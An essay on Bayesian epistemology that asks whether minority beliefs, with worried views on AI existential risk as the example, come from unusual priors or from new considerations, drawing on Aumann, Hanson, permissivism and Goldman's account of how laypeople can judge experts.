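# Whether unusual beliefs come from unusual priors or from new considerations

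## The question, and what counts as a prior or a new consideration

An outlier view is a belief that a small group holds but that most people who seem equally able to judge the matter reject. The group may have started from unusual assumptions, so that nothing its members have learned since would persuade someone who started from more ordinary ones. Or its members may know of an observation, argument or possibility that the majority has never considered. The group's confidence gives an outsider little reason to change their mind if it comes only from unusual assumptions, but if the group has found a good argument, the outsider should examine it.

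The dispute over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is one example. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Half were worried, and all of these were specialists. The other half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of high accuracy on short-range questions. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, after eight weeks of reading and argument the median worried participant gave a probability of 20% and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. If we treat the 20% as the outlier view, the question is whether it came from an unusual prior or from new considerations.

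### Three routes to the same 20%

Bayes' rule, which goes back to a paper of 1763 by Thomas Bayes, is the standard account of how evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same thing as odds of 1 to 4. The rule, as in the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, is then a single multiplication:

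posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives a claim before considering a particular body of evidence or argument, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because the evidence is equally probable either way.

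Now take three people who all give some claim a probability of 20%.

| Person | Prior probability | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 250 | 250 to 999 | 20% |
| Tomas | 2% | 1 to 49 | 12.25 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Ines | 20% | 1 to 4 | 1 (no evidence) | 1 to 4 | 20% |

Ruth began as a near-total sceptic and then met evidence that she takes, rightly or wrongly, to be very strong. Tomas began doubtful and met evidence of moderate strength. Ines started at 20% and has met no new evidence. All three now give the same number, 20%, but a sceptic could learn a great deal from Ruth and nothing from Ines.

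The same problem affects any gap between two people. In odds, 20% is about 208 times 0.12%. That factor must equal the ratio between the worried and sceptical parties' prior odds multiplied by the ratio between their likelihood ratios, which gives one equation with two unknowns. The whole difference could come from their priors or from how they read the evidence, or each could contribute a factor of about 14.

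If people can agree on how strong the evidence is, they can work backwards through Bayes' rule to find the prior. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) surveys this technique. Someone who ends at 20% and gives the evidence a likelihood ratio of 10 must have started at odds of 1 to 40, or about 2.4%. Others can then ask whether 2.4% was reasonable given what people already knew. The method suits a medical trial, where the ratio can be calculated from the data. For a catastrophe that has never happened, much of the disagreement is about how strong the evidence is.

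### Why the division blurs

Real people are harder to classify than Ruth, Tomas and Ines, partly because a prior is always relative to some new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the word as shorthand for the probabilities a person has before acquiring the new evidence in question. Once Ruth has absorbed her evidence, 20% is her prior for whatever evidence comes next. A friend who meets her a year later and argues with her only about that week's news will conclude that she has a strange prior, and relative to that news, she does. So "They just have different priors" may only mean that one person had already learned something relevant before the conversation began.

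Arguments are harder to classify because they add no data. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity implies the drift. His confidence in the theory rose without any new observation, and it seems plain that it should have. Defenders of Bayes' rule commonly reply that Einstein learned the logical fact that the theory implies the old observation, and updated on it. The reply is awkward, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because standard probability theory seems to require a reasoner who makes no logical errors and so has no logical facts left to learn. *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper on assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, starts from the same problem. A person who is unsure what a known computation will output can and should reduce that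 uncertainty by thinking, without observing anything.

An argument is a consideration, but its effect on a person's belief depends on whether they have already taken it into account. Someone who had never thought of it may change their view a lot. For someone who worked it out years ago, hearing it again has a likelihood ratio of 1, so if a lecture on it leaves her belief unchanged, that doesn't show she has a stubborn prior.

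### Possibilities nobody had thought of

Applying Bayes' rule to a possibility requires a prior probability for it, and someone who has never conceived of the possibility has none, not even a low one. Philosophers call first conceiving of a possibility awareness growth. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* distinguishes two forms of it, using the example of a woman who expects tonight's film to be a thriller or a comedy, in French or in German. She might realize that the language could be easy or difficult, which splits her existing possibilities into finer ones. Or she might realize that the film could be a drama, a possibility missing from her original list.

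The economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for both cases, called Reverse Bayesianism (unrelated to the statisticians' method). Under this rule, a new idea should leave the ratios between the old possibilities unchanged. If German was twice as likely as French before she thought of dramas, it should be twice as likely afterwards. This sensible-sounding rule leaves open the most important number, the probability of the new idea. Suppose two people each hold two theories in the ratio 1 to 2 and then hear of the same third theory. The ratios become 1 to 2 to x, where x can be any number. One person sets x at 0.75, which gives the new theory a probability of 20%, and the other sets it at 0.003, which gives it 0.1%. Choosing x is not an update, because neither person had an earlier probability for the new theory, and x is not a prior in the ordinary sense, because they chose it after hearing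 the theory.

Steele and Stefánsson also argue that the rule does not hold in general, because a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. For example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she was working late, and he concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests something he had not thought of, that they might be planning his surprise party. An affair now looks less likely relative to their being just friends. In the same way, a group that has thought of more possibilities than its critics may come to disagree with them even on questions that both sides have long understood.

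One proposed remedy is to reserve some probability in advance for a catch-all, "something I have not thought of". A newly conceived theory then draws on the reserve. But one must still decide how much of the reserve should go to this theory and how much should stay for others not yet imagined, which is much the same problem as deciding the size of x. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, holds that orthodox Bayesianism has no answer for completely new possibilities, and proposes treating the change in what a person is aware of as a separate step that comes before assigning probabilities.

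The problem also applies to the majority. One writer in the forum thread *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* doubts that most machine-learning researchers have any mental state that a probability of AI catastrophe would describe well. The writer thinks they are more likely to filter out the hypothesis for lack of evidence. If so, it is a mistake to picture most of the field as having weighed the claim and arrived at 0.1%.

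### Trust in long arguments, and the choice of comparison

The Forecasting Research Institute found that its worried participants put more weight on theoretical arguments with many logical steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help with forecasting. People already hold these attitudes to this kind of evidence when they enter the debate. A made-up case shows how much the attitudes can matter.

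Suppose two people both give a claim 2% and then hear the same long argument for it. If arguments of this kind are reliable, one this good turns up half the time when its conclusion is true and once in 200 times when it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 100. If they are unreliable, one this good turns up half the time either way. A listener who is 90% sure that such arguments are reliable should use a ratio of 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 9, and end near 16%. The ratio falls from 100 to 9 because the 10% chance that such arguments are unreliable accounts for most of the denominator. A listener who is only 10% sure gets a ratio of about 1.1 and stays near 2%. The two listeners had the same prior on the claim and disagree because they had different priors about how reliable such arguments are. In the formula, though, their disagreement appears entirely in the likelihood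 ratio, where one would look for new considerations.

The choice of comparison works similarly. The institute's sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction look improbable. The worried participants started from what happened to less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents, when humans arrived. Each comparison is a reference class, a set of past cases that a person treats as similar to the current one, and it gives them a starting probability before they examine any facts about AI.

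A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, prompted a small dispute of this sort. The post suggested that someone who has only just heard of certain dangers may reasonably give each about a 10% chance of being a major threat to human survival. A commenter objected that many ideas provoke a first reaction of "maybe that could be huge". If 99 in 100 of those later fall to 1%, and the remaining one proves certain, the right initial figure is at most 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or roughly 2%. The reply was that 10% applied only to the most plausible handful, such as nuclear war, pandemics and (in the 1960s and 70s) overpopulation, and that something like honeybee collapse should start below 1%. The fivefold difference came from disagreement about which ideas belong in the set, not from evidence about any particular danger.

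Philosophers know a simpler version of this difficulty. Someone might know only that the side of a square is between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If she spreads her probability evenly over lengths, the chance that the side is under 2 centimetres is one in three. If she spreads it evenly over areas, from 1 to 16 square centimetres, the chance is one in five. She knows the same thing in both cases but has described it differently. Whether two people can both be reasonable in starting from such different places is a separate, contested question. But the forum post argues that where a danger is hard to analyse, evidence and argument can move people only so far, and the starting point then settles most of the answer. The post also concedes that it is not very clear what "prior" means in such a case.

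### Other explanations for a gap

People also disagree because someone, in the group or in the majority, has reasoned badly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a pattern in which a new AI system such as GPT-4 comes out, people try it, and many who had not worried about AI risk begin to worry. That makes sense if the system's abilities surprised them, or if they learned something else at the same time, such as that concerned experts were quitting their jobs. It makes much less sense if they expected the progress. Someone who thinks a far stronger system is 50% likely to arrive within two years, and who expects its arrival to raise their estimate of the risk to 10%, should already put the risk at 5% or above. If they put it at 1%, their later alarm will look like a response to new evidence when it is a late correction. The Forecasting Research Institute did not rule out that motivated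 reasoning, the habit of believing what suits one, plays some role in the dispute.

Correcting an error is sometimes hard to distinguish from meeting a new consideration. In another version of the cinema example, the woman already thinks the owner is simple-minded. When she notices that films differ in how difficult their language is, she infers that tonight's film will have easy language and is therefore probably a thriller. A critic could say that she should have expected a simple film all along. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she already had most of what the inference required, but lacked what she had just noticed. The same difficulty probably arises in many exchanges between a small group and its critics.

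Values can also produce a gap. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, another forum post, reports Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's criticism that the study of existential risk is dominated by utilitarianism, the view that right action maximises total welfare. They argue that this view does not represent most people's morality and may bias the field's estimates. Strictly, a person's values should not affect how probable she thinks anything is, but they can easily affect which dangers she chooses to study and how small a probability alarms her. One of the institute's sceptics remarked that for their side "a 1% risk is a high risk", so someone can give a low estimate and still be concerned.

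Finally, the parties may be using the same words for different things. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute merely verbal when nothing important about the subject depends on how people use the words. A simple check is to ban the disputed word and see whether the parties still disagree. The institute gave both groups the same definition of existential catastrophe, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% is unlikely to be merely verbal. But one reader of its summary commented that they thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than "extremely bad outcomes" in general, so a loosely worded survey could get either estimate from them. When the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the worried and 30% for the sceptics. This near-agreement doesn't settle the dispute about this century, but it suggests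 that much of that dispute is about how soon things go wrong and how badly.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

No single kind of evidence determines both unknowns in the equation. Formal theory establishes what a lasting disagreement would imply about ideally rational people, which mainly helps show where real people depart from the ideal. Psychological experiments can identify the mistakes outsiders make when they explain someone else's belief. Historical cases can show what changed critics' minds about earlier warnings, though people remember the vindicated warnings best. The history of a community may show whether its members held the view before they joined. Surveys record people's final estimates but provide little information about how they reached them. A persuasion trial comes closer to isolating the effect of a consideration because it measures how far an argument moves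 people who had not met it, although a bad argument can move people too. Structured debates can identify where two sides begin to disagree. Only forecasts that have come due bear directly on who was right, and so far they cover only short-range questions.

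## What the theory of belief says about lasting disagreement

When two people still disagree after a long argument, one of them often says they must have different priors. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have worked out when ideally rational people could still disagree in this way. The conditions are harder to meet than most people expect, and they suggest where to look when real people disagree.

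### Aumann's theorem

The best-known result is in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), by the mathematician Robert Aumann. He considers two people who have different information but a common prior, which means they would give every claim the same probability if they had the same information. Suppose their present probabilities for some claim are common knowledge, so that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that the two probabilities must then be equal.

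Aumann gave an example to show why the endless layers of knowledge matter, and it is easier to follow with cards. Someone draws a card at random from four cards numbered 1 to 4. Anna learns only whether it is from the low pair (1 or 2) or the high pair (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. Both consider the claim that the card is either the 1 or the 4. Suppose it is the 1. Anna knows that it is the 1 or the 2, so she gives the claim a probability of one half. Ben knows that it is the 1, the 2 or the 3, so he gives it one third.

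Anna and Ben can each work out the other's probability before either speaks, and they still disagree. Anna knows the card is not the 4, so she knows Ben is at one third. Each pair contains one card that makes the claim true, so Ben knows Anna is at one half whichever pair she saw. But their probabilities are not common knowledge, because Ben does not know that Anna knows his. He cannot rule out the 3, and if the card were the 3, Anna would not know whether he was at one third or had seen the 4 and was certain.

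Anna and Ben now tell each other their probabilities and nothing else. Ben announces one third, which shows that the card is not the 4. Anna already knew that, so she answers that she is still at one half. If the card had been the 3, she would have learned from Ben's announcement that the claim was false and dropped to zero. Ben can therefore infer from her answer that the card is the 1 or the 2, and he moves to one half as well, so they agree.

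The general proof starts with the set of all situations that are still possible given what is publicly known. After the two announcements, these are the 1 and the 2. Anna's private information may divide this set into smaller pieces. If her probability for a claim is common knowledge, it must be the same in every piece, since otherwise somebody would have to allow that it might be something else. A claim that has the same probability in every piece has that probability over the whole set. Ben's information may divide the set differently, but the same reasoning applies to him. The common prior gives the claim one probability over the whole set, so Anna's and Ben's probabilities must both equal it.

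Aumann's other example uses a coin of unknown bias, where both people start out thinking every bias equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. The person who gets heads gives the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads, and the person who gets tails gives it one third. When they exchange these numbers, each can tell what the other saw, and both move to one half. Agreement takes longer if neither knows how many tosses the other had. Three heads in four tosses also leads to two thirds, so someone who hears "two thirds" cannot tell whether it came from one toss or four, and may reasonably trust their own tosses more. They would have to keep revising and announcing new numbers, but the theorem implies that the numbers would eventually match. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib quotes, explain the result intuitively by saying that another person's opinion is a powerful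 summary of everything that person knows.

### Which assumption fails when people go on disagreeing

The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups finished at 20% and 0.12% even though each knew roughly where the other stood. Some assumption of the theorem must have failed, and the common prior is the obvious candidate. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* quotes the economist Stephen Morris, who reasons that people with common priors could never publicly disagree about anything. Since people do so all the time and seem rational, he concludes that the assumption must miss something important about the world.

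Aumann had anticipated this and thought the evidence inconclusive. People who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic mistakes, such as the biases that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had begun to document. Tversky had also suggested to him in conversation that people may disregard information because they find it unpleasant. If so, two people could share a prior and still disagree because one of them has reasoned badly, or because each thinks the other has.

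The philosopher Lederman also found that Aumann's proof relies on assumptions that his short statement of the theorem leaves out. It must be common knowledge between the two people which prior they share, that both update by Bayes' rule and only on truths, and that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Lederman constructs cases in which people share a prior, reason correctly and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities, yet their probabilities differ because one of these facts is true but not common knowledge. He also suspects that common knowledge is rarer than people tend to claim.

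Doubt about someone's prior can sharply reduce how far their opinion moves us, as the coin example shows. Ben has tossed the coin once, got tails, and puts the chance of heads at one third. Anna announces two thirds. If Ben were sure that she shared his prior and had tossed once, he would move to one half. But he might think it equally likely that she is an optimist who would have announced two thirds without tossing. An optimist was certain to announce that figure, while someone with Ben's prior would have done so only after tossing heads, which Ben gives a one-in-three chance. Her announcement would therefore make him 75% sure that she is an optimist, and he would move only from 33% to 37.5%.

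Anna may in fact have the same prior as Ben. Outsiders who suspect that a small group has odd priors are in Ben's position, and they will learn little from the group's confidence even if their suspicion is wrong.

A similar result holds without the endless layers of knowledge that real people never have. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes a more ordinary situation in his post *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. You estimate a quantity. You also estimate what another person will later say it is, and you tell them whether you expect them to be too high or too low. If you share a prior and both reason well, you cannot expect them to stay too high, because they will take your warning into account. Yet people constantly foresee this kind of disagreement, in experiments and in life. Hanson reports that the result still holds under many slight weakenings of the standard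 assumptions about rationality, but not under large differences in priors.

### Shared evidence and the merging of opinions

Different priors might not matter much if evidence eventually overwhelmed them. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when this happens. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains it, two people with different priors who watch the same stream of data forever will come to give the same probabilities to all future events, provided neither gives zero probability to something the other thinks could happen. If only one of them meets this condition, the theorem still applies, but only the other can be certain in advance that their opinions will merge.

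For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. One person thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it favours heads, and another thinks there is a 20% chance. They watch 150 tosses, of which 90 are heads. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. There are 30 more heads than tails, so each person's odds grow by a factor of about 190,000. The first person ends at 99.5% and the second above 99.99%. Their odds still differ by a factor of about 250, as they did at the start, but the difference hardly matters now that both are nearly certain.

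Someone who began with a probability of exactly zero would stay there, because no likelihood ratio can change a prior of zero. The theorem also doesn't guarantee agreement in the cases described earlier, where one group has thought of a possibility that its critics haven't.

The theorem also concerns the limit of unlimited data, but a person who warns of a catastrophe that can happen only once can't offer repeated trials like the 150 tosses. Even in principle, merging may be the exception. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* examines how generally merging fails and argues that theorists need to assume real restrictions on what people believe, preferably drawn from experiments on human behaviour.

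### Doubt about how to read the evidence

In the coin example both people knew exactly how often each kind of coin lands heads. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) proved that if people are even slightly unsure what the evidence indicates, their disagreement can be large and permanent.

Their simplest example has two possible states of the world, A and B, and an endless stream of public signals, each of which points to one or the other. In a version with made-up numbers, Dora is almost sure that the share of signals pointing to A will settle very close to 60% if A is true and 40% if B is true. Emil is almost sure that it will settle very close to 62% if A is true and 38% if B is true. Each also gives a tiny probability to the signals being meaningless, in which case any share could turn up. Dora starts with a probability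 of one third for A, and Emil with two thirds.

| Long-run share of signals pointing to A | Dora's final probability for A | Emil's final probability for A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 1/3 | almost 1 | about 2/3 |
| 60% | almost 1 | 2/3 | about 1/3 |
| 50% | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 40% | almost 0 | 2/3 | about 2/3 |
| 38% | 1/3 | almost 0 | about 1/3 |

If the share settles at 60%, Dora sees what she expected and becomes nearly certain of A. Emil's theory of the signals made that share almost impossible, so he decides that the signals mean nothing and returns to his prior. Whatever the share is, their probabilities for A end up at least one third apart, although they have seen the same infinite evidence.

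Before any signals arrive, Dora and Emil are each almost sure of learning the truth and almost sure that the other will not. This holds even if both start by giving A a probability of one half and disagree only about what signs of A would look like. In that case, Dora expects to end up nearly certain while Emil stays at one half, and Emil expects the reverse.

This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins. Dora and Emil come to agree about future signals, since both can see that the share is 60% and expect it to stay there. They disagree about what the signals indicate, which is usually what people care about. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that an economist judging a policy wants to know its effects, not the figure in the next study. Two people in the dispute over AI could likewise learn to predict every test result equally well without coming any closer to agreeing on whether the results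 are a sign of danger.

More evidence of the same kind can sometimes make people doubt it. Suppose inspectors find nuclear residue at a site in a country suspected of a secret weapons programme. That is strong evidence of a programme, and residue at three sites would be conclusive. But if the inspectors then found residue everywhere, few people would conclude that every building contained a nuclear facility. They would start to wonder whether the instruments were faulty.

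The result shows that for any standard model, some small doubt would destroy agreement, but not that every small doubt would. In one standard example, the outcome depends on how probable each person thinks large departures from the expected share are. Agreement survives if that probability falls exponentially with the size of the departure, as in a normal distribution, but is fragile if it falls more slowly. The paper also proves that two people's beliefs can come very close and stay close for a long time before finer details of the evidence drive them apart again.

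### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

If evidence need not remove differences in priors, it matters whether those differences were reasonable to begin with. Some theorists simply assert that such differences are never reasonable. The economist John Harsanyi held that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Others find this assertion unconvincing. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, tried to replace it with an argument that begins with the origins of priors.

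Suppose you are convinced that fleas sing, then learn that you believe this because an experimenter altered your brain to give you odd beliefs. You would probably think it irrational to keep believing it. Now suppose there were a gene for optimism, and that you inherited it from your mother while your sister inherited pessimism from your father. It seems just as odd to be more hopeful than your sister about something like the economy because of the genes you each happened to inherit.

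The standard model of rational belief has no room for this thought, because everyone in it is always certain what everyone's prior is. Hanson therefore built a larger model around it. Imagine yourself at a stage before you have any prior. You are uncertain what the world is like, and also uncertain which priors nature will hand to you and to everyone else. Your probabilities over all these combinations are your pre-prior. Hanson's pre-rationality condition then connects the two:

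qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

Here E is any event in the world, p₁ to pₙ are the priors that the n people receive, pᵢ is your own, and qᵢ is your pre-prior. The condition requires your prior for E to equal the probability you would reach if you started from your pre-prior and learned who had received which prior. So your prior should already account correctly for the fact that you were given it.

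Only your own prior appears on the right-hand side. It follows that once you know your own prior, learning anyone else's gives you no more information about E. It also follows that your own prior must be informative, meaning you have to believe that you would have received a prior more favourable to E only in circumstances where E was more likely.

Hanson's main example is a pair of astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is open and infinite or closed and finite. Suppose one has a prior of 70% for an open universe and the other has 30%. If the 70% astronomer is pre-rational, his pre-prior must give an open universe 70% given these priors, and 30% given that the two priors were swapped. But if he also believes that a swap was just as likely in an open universe as in a closed one, then the swap carries no information about the universe, and the two figures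 would have to be equal. To keep his 70%, he must instead believe that he in particular tends to get a prior that fits the actual universe, and that his colleague's prior fits it only so far as it happens to vary with his own.

Ordinary beliefs about heredity don't support anything like that. The rules of genetic inheritance are the same for each astronomer, and genes don't vary with the size of the universe. Hanson thinks the same of culture, since standard accounts of how children absorb beliefs from adults give no reason to think that some children pick up truer starting assumptions. A child who learns more from what adults say has better information rather than a better prior.

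He concludes that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. The argument relies only on consistency within one person's beliefs and the common view that nature did not single that person out, so people need not share pre-priors.

### Objections to pre-rationality

Wei Dai, writing on the forum LessWrong, tested the condition on an imagined robot. Its programmer tosses a coin to decide whether to make it an optimist or a pessimist about how a second coin will land. The robot is made an optimist and learns how this was decided. To be pre-rational, it would have to believe that the two coins were connected, so that it would have been a pessimist only if the second coin was less likely to land heads. But the programmer assures it that they aren't connected. The robot's beliefs break no law of probability, yet no acceptable pre-prior fits them. Wei Dai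 took this to mean that the condition implicitly assumes a rational creator.

Abram Demski, in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, thinks this misreads Hanson. He reads Hanson as saying that people who learn their optimism came from the genes they happened to inherit should move towards the average for the species, and that doing so makes them pre-rational. On this reading, Hanson is not claiming that people should regard inherited priors as rational. Demski agrees that something is wrong with a robot that knows its prior came from a coin toss and keeps it anyway.

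Wei Dai also objected that it is unclear how the robot is supposed to change its beliefs, and this seems to be the better of his two objections. The optimistic robot is also optimistic about the second coin, so it has no reason to change. Hanson replied in the discussion under Demski's post that he was proposing one constraint on rational belief, and that a procedure for becoming rational from any starting point is too much to ask. That is fair, but it only partly answers the objection. Demski responded that nobody should demand such a procedure at the outset, but that a lasting failure to find one would count against the constraint.

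Demski's deeper worry is that no actual person ever had a pre-prior, so it isn't clear why a rule about pre-priors should bind anybody. He gives the example of a robot with memory that cosmic rays occasionally corrupt. A designer could sensibly build the robot to repair its beliefs when it finds evidence of damage. That looks like the kind of correction Hanson wants, and it needs no pre-prior, but Demski does not know how to state the general rule.

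The condition may also be too strong. It covers the priors a person might have had as well as the one she has, and the astronomers' contradiction appears only because of this. Someone can sensibly think, "If fanatics had raised me, I would have been a fanatic, and I would have been wrong." But this violates the condition, which requires her to believe that the fanatical prior would have fitted the facts in those circumstances.

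Even people who accept Hanson's diagnosis can doubt his remedy. One commenter on Demski's post imagined that everyone's prior for some claim comes from rolling a die and dividing by ten, which gives something between 10% and 60%. The commenter questioned why anyone should move to the average of 35%, since the average of many worthless guesses looks just as worthless. Another correctly replied that averaging removes random variation without adding bias. Moving to the average reduces the expected squared error from about 0.15 to about 0.12 if the claim is false, and from about 0.45 to about 0.42 if it is true. This corrects for individual quirks but not for errors that the whole population shares. An outlier group might have drifted away from a sound average or escaped a common mistake, and we can't tell which by averaging.

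The argument probably does not prove that rational people must share a prior. But despite the objections, someone who learns that her starting assumptions came from a process with no connection to the truth has some reason to trust them less. The problem is most serious where evidence cannot correct her. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes an AI system whose drunken programmer set its general level of optimism by hitting number keys at random. The system learns to predict the world accurately, but the setting still skews its views about anything it doesn't know.

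### The defence of personal probabilities

Economists usually assume, without much argument, that people have common priors, meaning that they start from the same probabilities. Most economists use a theory of choice from the statistician Leonard Savage, which uses each person's choices to derive how likely she thinks each outcome is and how much she values it. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asked why economists readily accept that people value different things but not that they may start from different probabilities.

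Wei Dai used the same parallel to argue against Hanson. If a person should discount her priors because they came from a genetic lottery, she should apparently discount her values for the same reason, and rational people would all have to want the same things. Dai thought this was absurd. Hanson replied that beliefs are about the world and values are about the person who has them, so a person's values can reasonably change when she changes and the world does not.

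Probabilities and values are hard to separate in practice. Someone who gives a disaster a 1% probability and counts it as a loss of 100 will make the same choices as someone who gives it 0.1% and counts it as a loss of 1,000, because the products are equal. Nobody could tell from their choices alone which one had the unusual probability. *Rationality Requires Common Priors* accepts this but argues that calling an event unlikely means something different from calling it unimportant.

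Some theorists go further than Morris. *Where Do Bayesian Priors Come From* quotes the statistician Bruno de Finetti, for whom a person's evaluation of a probability "is, simply, what it is", however reasonable or unreasonable others find it. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in rejecting the usual objection to such tolerance, that economists who may assign people any priors can explain any behaviour, and looks for substantial results that still hold when priors differ. This is a good reason for economists to let priors differ in their models. It does not make the differences reasonable, since a model can accurately describe people who think unreasonably.

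### Whether one body of evidence allows two reasonable beliefs

Philosophers debate this question in terms of uniqueness and permissivism. The uniqueness thesis, which Lederman takes from Roger White, is that a given body of evidence allows only one fully rational attitude to any claim. In terms of probabilities, this means there is a single correct prior. Permissivism is the opposite view, that the same evidence can make more than one attitude rational.

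White's best-known argument against permissivism is that it seems to make weighing evidence pointless. If the evidence in a trial rationally permitted both believing the defendant guilty and believing him innocent, a juror who studied it carefully could rationally reach either belief. It seems she would be no more likely to reach the truth than if she had taken a pill that gave her one of the two beliefs at random.

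Miriam Schoenfield, who defends permissivism, replies that people assess evidence by standards, and that more than one set of standards can be reasonable. By the juror's own standards, following them is likely to lead her to the right verdict and taking the pill is not, so she does not regard her verdict as random. She may know that she would have acquired other standards if she had grown up elsewhere, but Schoenfield thinks this need not shake her confidence if those standards would also have been reasonable.

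Hanson would ask why the juror's standards, rather than her neighbour's, should lead to the truth. The juror can answer only by using her own standards, and the neighbour can do the same. A permissivist may accept this, since everyone has to start from some standards and nobody can check them all from outside. But the juror's answer will persuade only people who already share her standards.

Disagreement among experts does not settle whether uniqueness is true. Jurors who have sincerely deliberated and scientists who have debated for decades can still disagree, though they seem rational and well aware of each other's opinions. If uniqueness and Aumann's theorem together ruled out such disagreement, its existence would count against uniqueness. Lederman exposed the theorem's hidden assumptions to block this argument, and he seems to have succeeded. A believer in uniqueness can say that the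 scientists share the one correct prior but lack common knowledge that they do.

### What an appeal to different priors leaves out

If the entire gap between the worried specialists and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project came from their priors, that would explain why eight weeks of argument barely moved them, but it would not make either side's prior reasonable. The man who thinks that fleas sing can also truthfully say that he has an unusual prior, and he may update on every new observation without error. *Rationality of Belief*, an essay by economic theorists, concludes that following the Bayesian approach is neither sufficient nor necessary for rational belief.

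A permissivist can defend the group by saying that its members may be entitled to their belief, but that gives an outsider no reason to share it. Aumann observed that reconciling probabilities makes sense if people are in effect exchanging information, but not if their differences are innate. A small group that attributes its belief to its priors therefore implies that its confidence gives outsiders no information.

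To justify the belief, the group's members would have to say where the prior came from. If they were anxious people to begin with, or grew up on stories about the end of the world, they have some reason to discount it themselves. They might instead say that years of work on similar problems gave them a feel for which dangers are real. That is a much better answer, but it means they learned something, so what looked like a prior is at least partly the product of considerations. They may not be able to put everything they learned into words, but outsiders can still ask what the experience was and whether people who have had it tend to judge such dangers well.

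The majority also has to show that its probability of 0.12% came from something connected with the truth. The number of people who share that probability does not show this.

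## Signs that separate odd priors from new considerations

Someone who can follow an outlier group's whole argument can judge directly whether its members have learned something. Most outsiders lack the training or time to do this, so they have to rely on signs they can check without being experts.

### What a layperson can check

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had called such trust blind, because the layperson lacks the experts' reasons. Goldman answered that someone who lacks an expert's reasons can still have grounds for thinking that she has good ones. He listed five kinds of evidence:

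- the arguments each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
- how many other experts agree with each
- what other experts think of each one's competence, including her credentials
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's track record

A layperson usually can't check an argument's technical premises but can watch how a debate goes. If one expert can reply to everything her rival offers, and the rival can never reply to her, she probably knows more, even if the listener can't judge any of the replies. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign, since a well-coached witness can also give them.

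Credentials show that established experts think a person has mastered the field's methods and basic facts, so they are a poor guide when a small group claims the field has missed something. Evidence about a person's interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect, because the field's members will vouch for one another.

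Goldman thought that track records might be the best of the five, though a layperson can only occasionally learn them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether laypeople can reliably reach a better justified judgement when experts conflict. But an outsider who cannot tell who is right may still be able to tell how a group formed its belief, and Goldman's analysis of numbers is especially useful for that.

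### Why a guru's followers add nothing

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose the guru would accept a certain claim with a probability of 60% if it were true and 20% if it were false. His belief then has a likelihood ratio of 3. The ratio for the guru and one follower together is:

combined ratio = (chance the guru believes it if true ÷ chance he believes it if false) × (chance the follower agrees with him if it is true ÷ chance the follower agrees with him if it is false)

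A slavish follower is certain to agree with the guru whatever the facts are, so the second bracket is 1 ÷ 1 and the combined ratio stays at 3. Adding a thousand such followers doesn't change it. A less devoted follower who copies the guru 80% of the time regardless of the facts doesn't change it either, because 0.8 ÷ 0.8 is also 1.

Another believer adds evidence only if she would have been less likely to believe the claim if it were false. Someone who checks the guru's reasoning might agree with him 90% of the time when he is right and 45% of the time when he is wrong, so her agreement doubles the ratio from 3 to 6. If someone as reliable as the guru instead investigates the claim without him and agrees, the ratio triples to 9.

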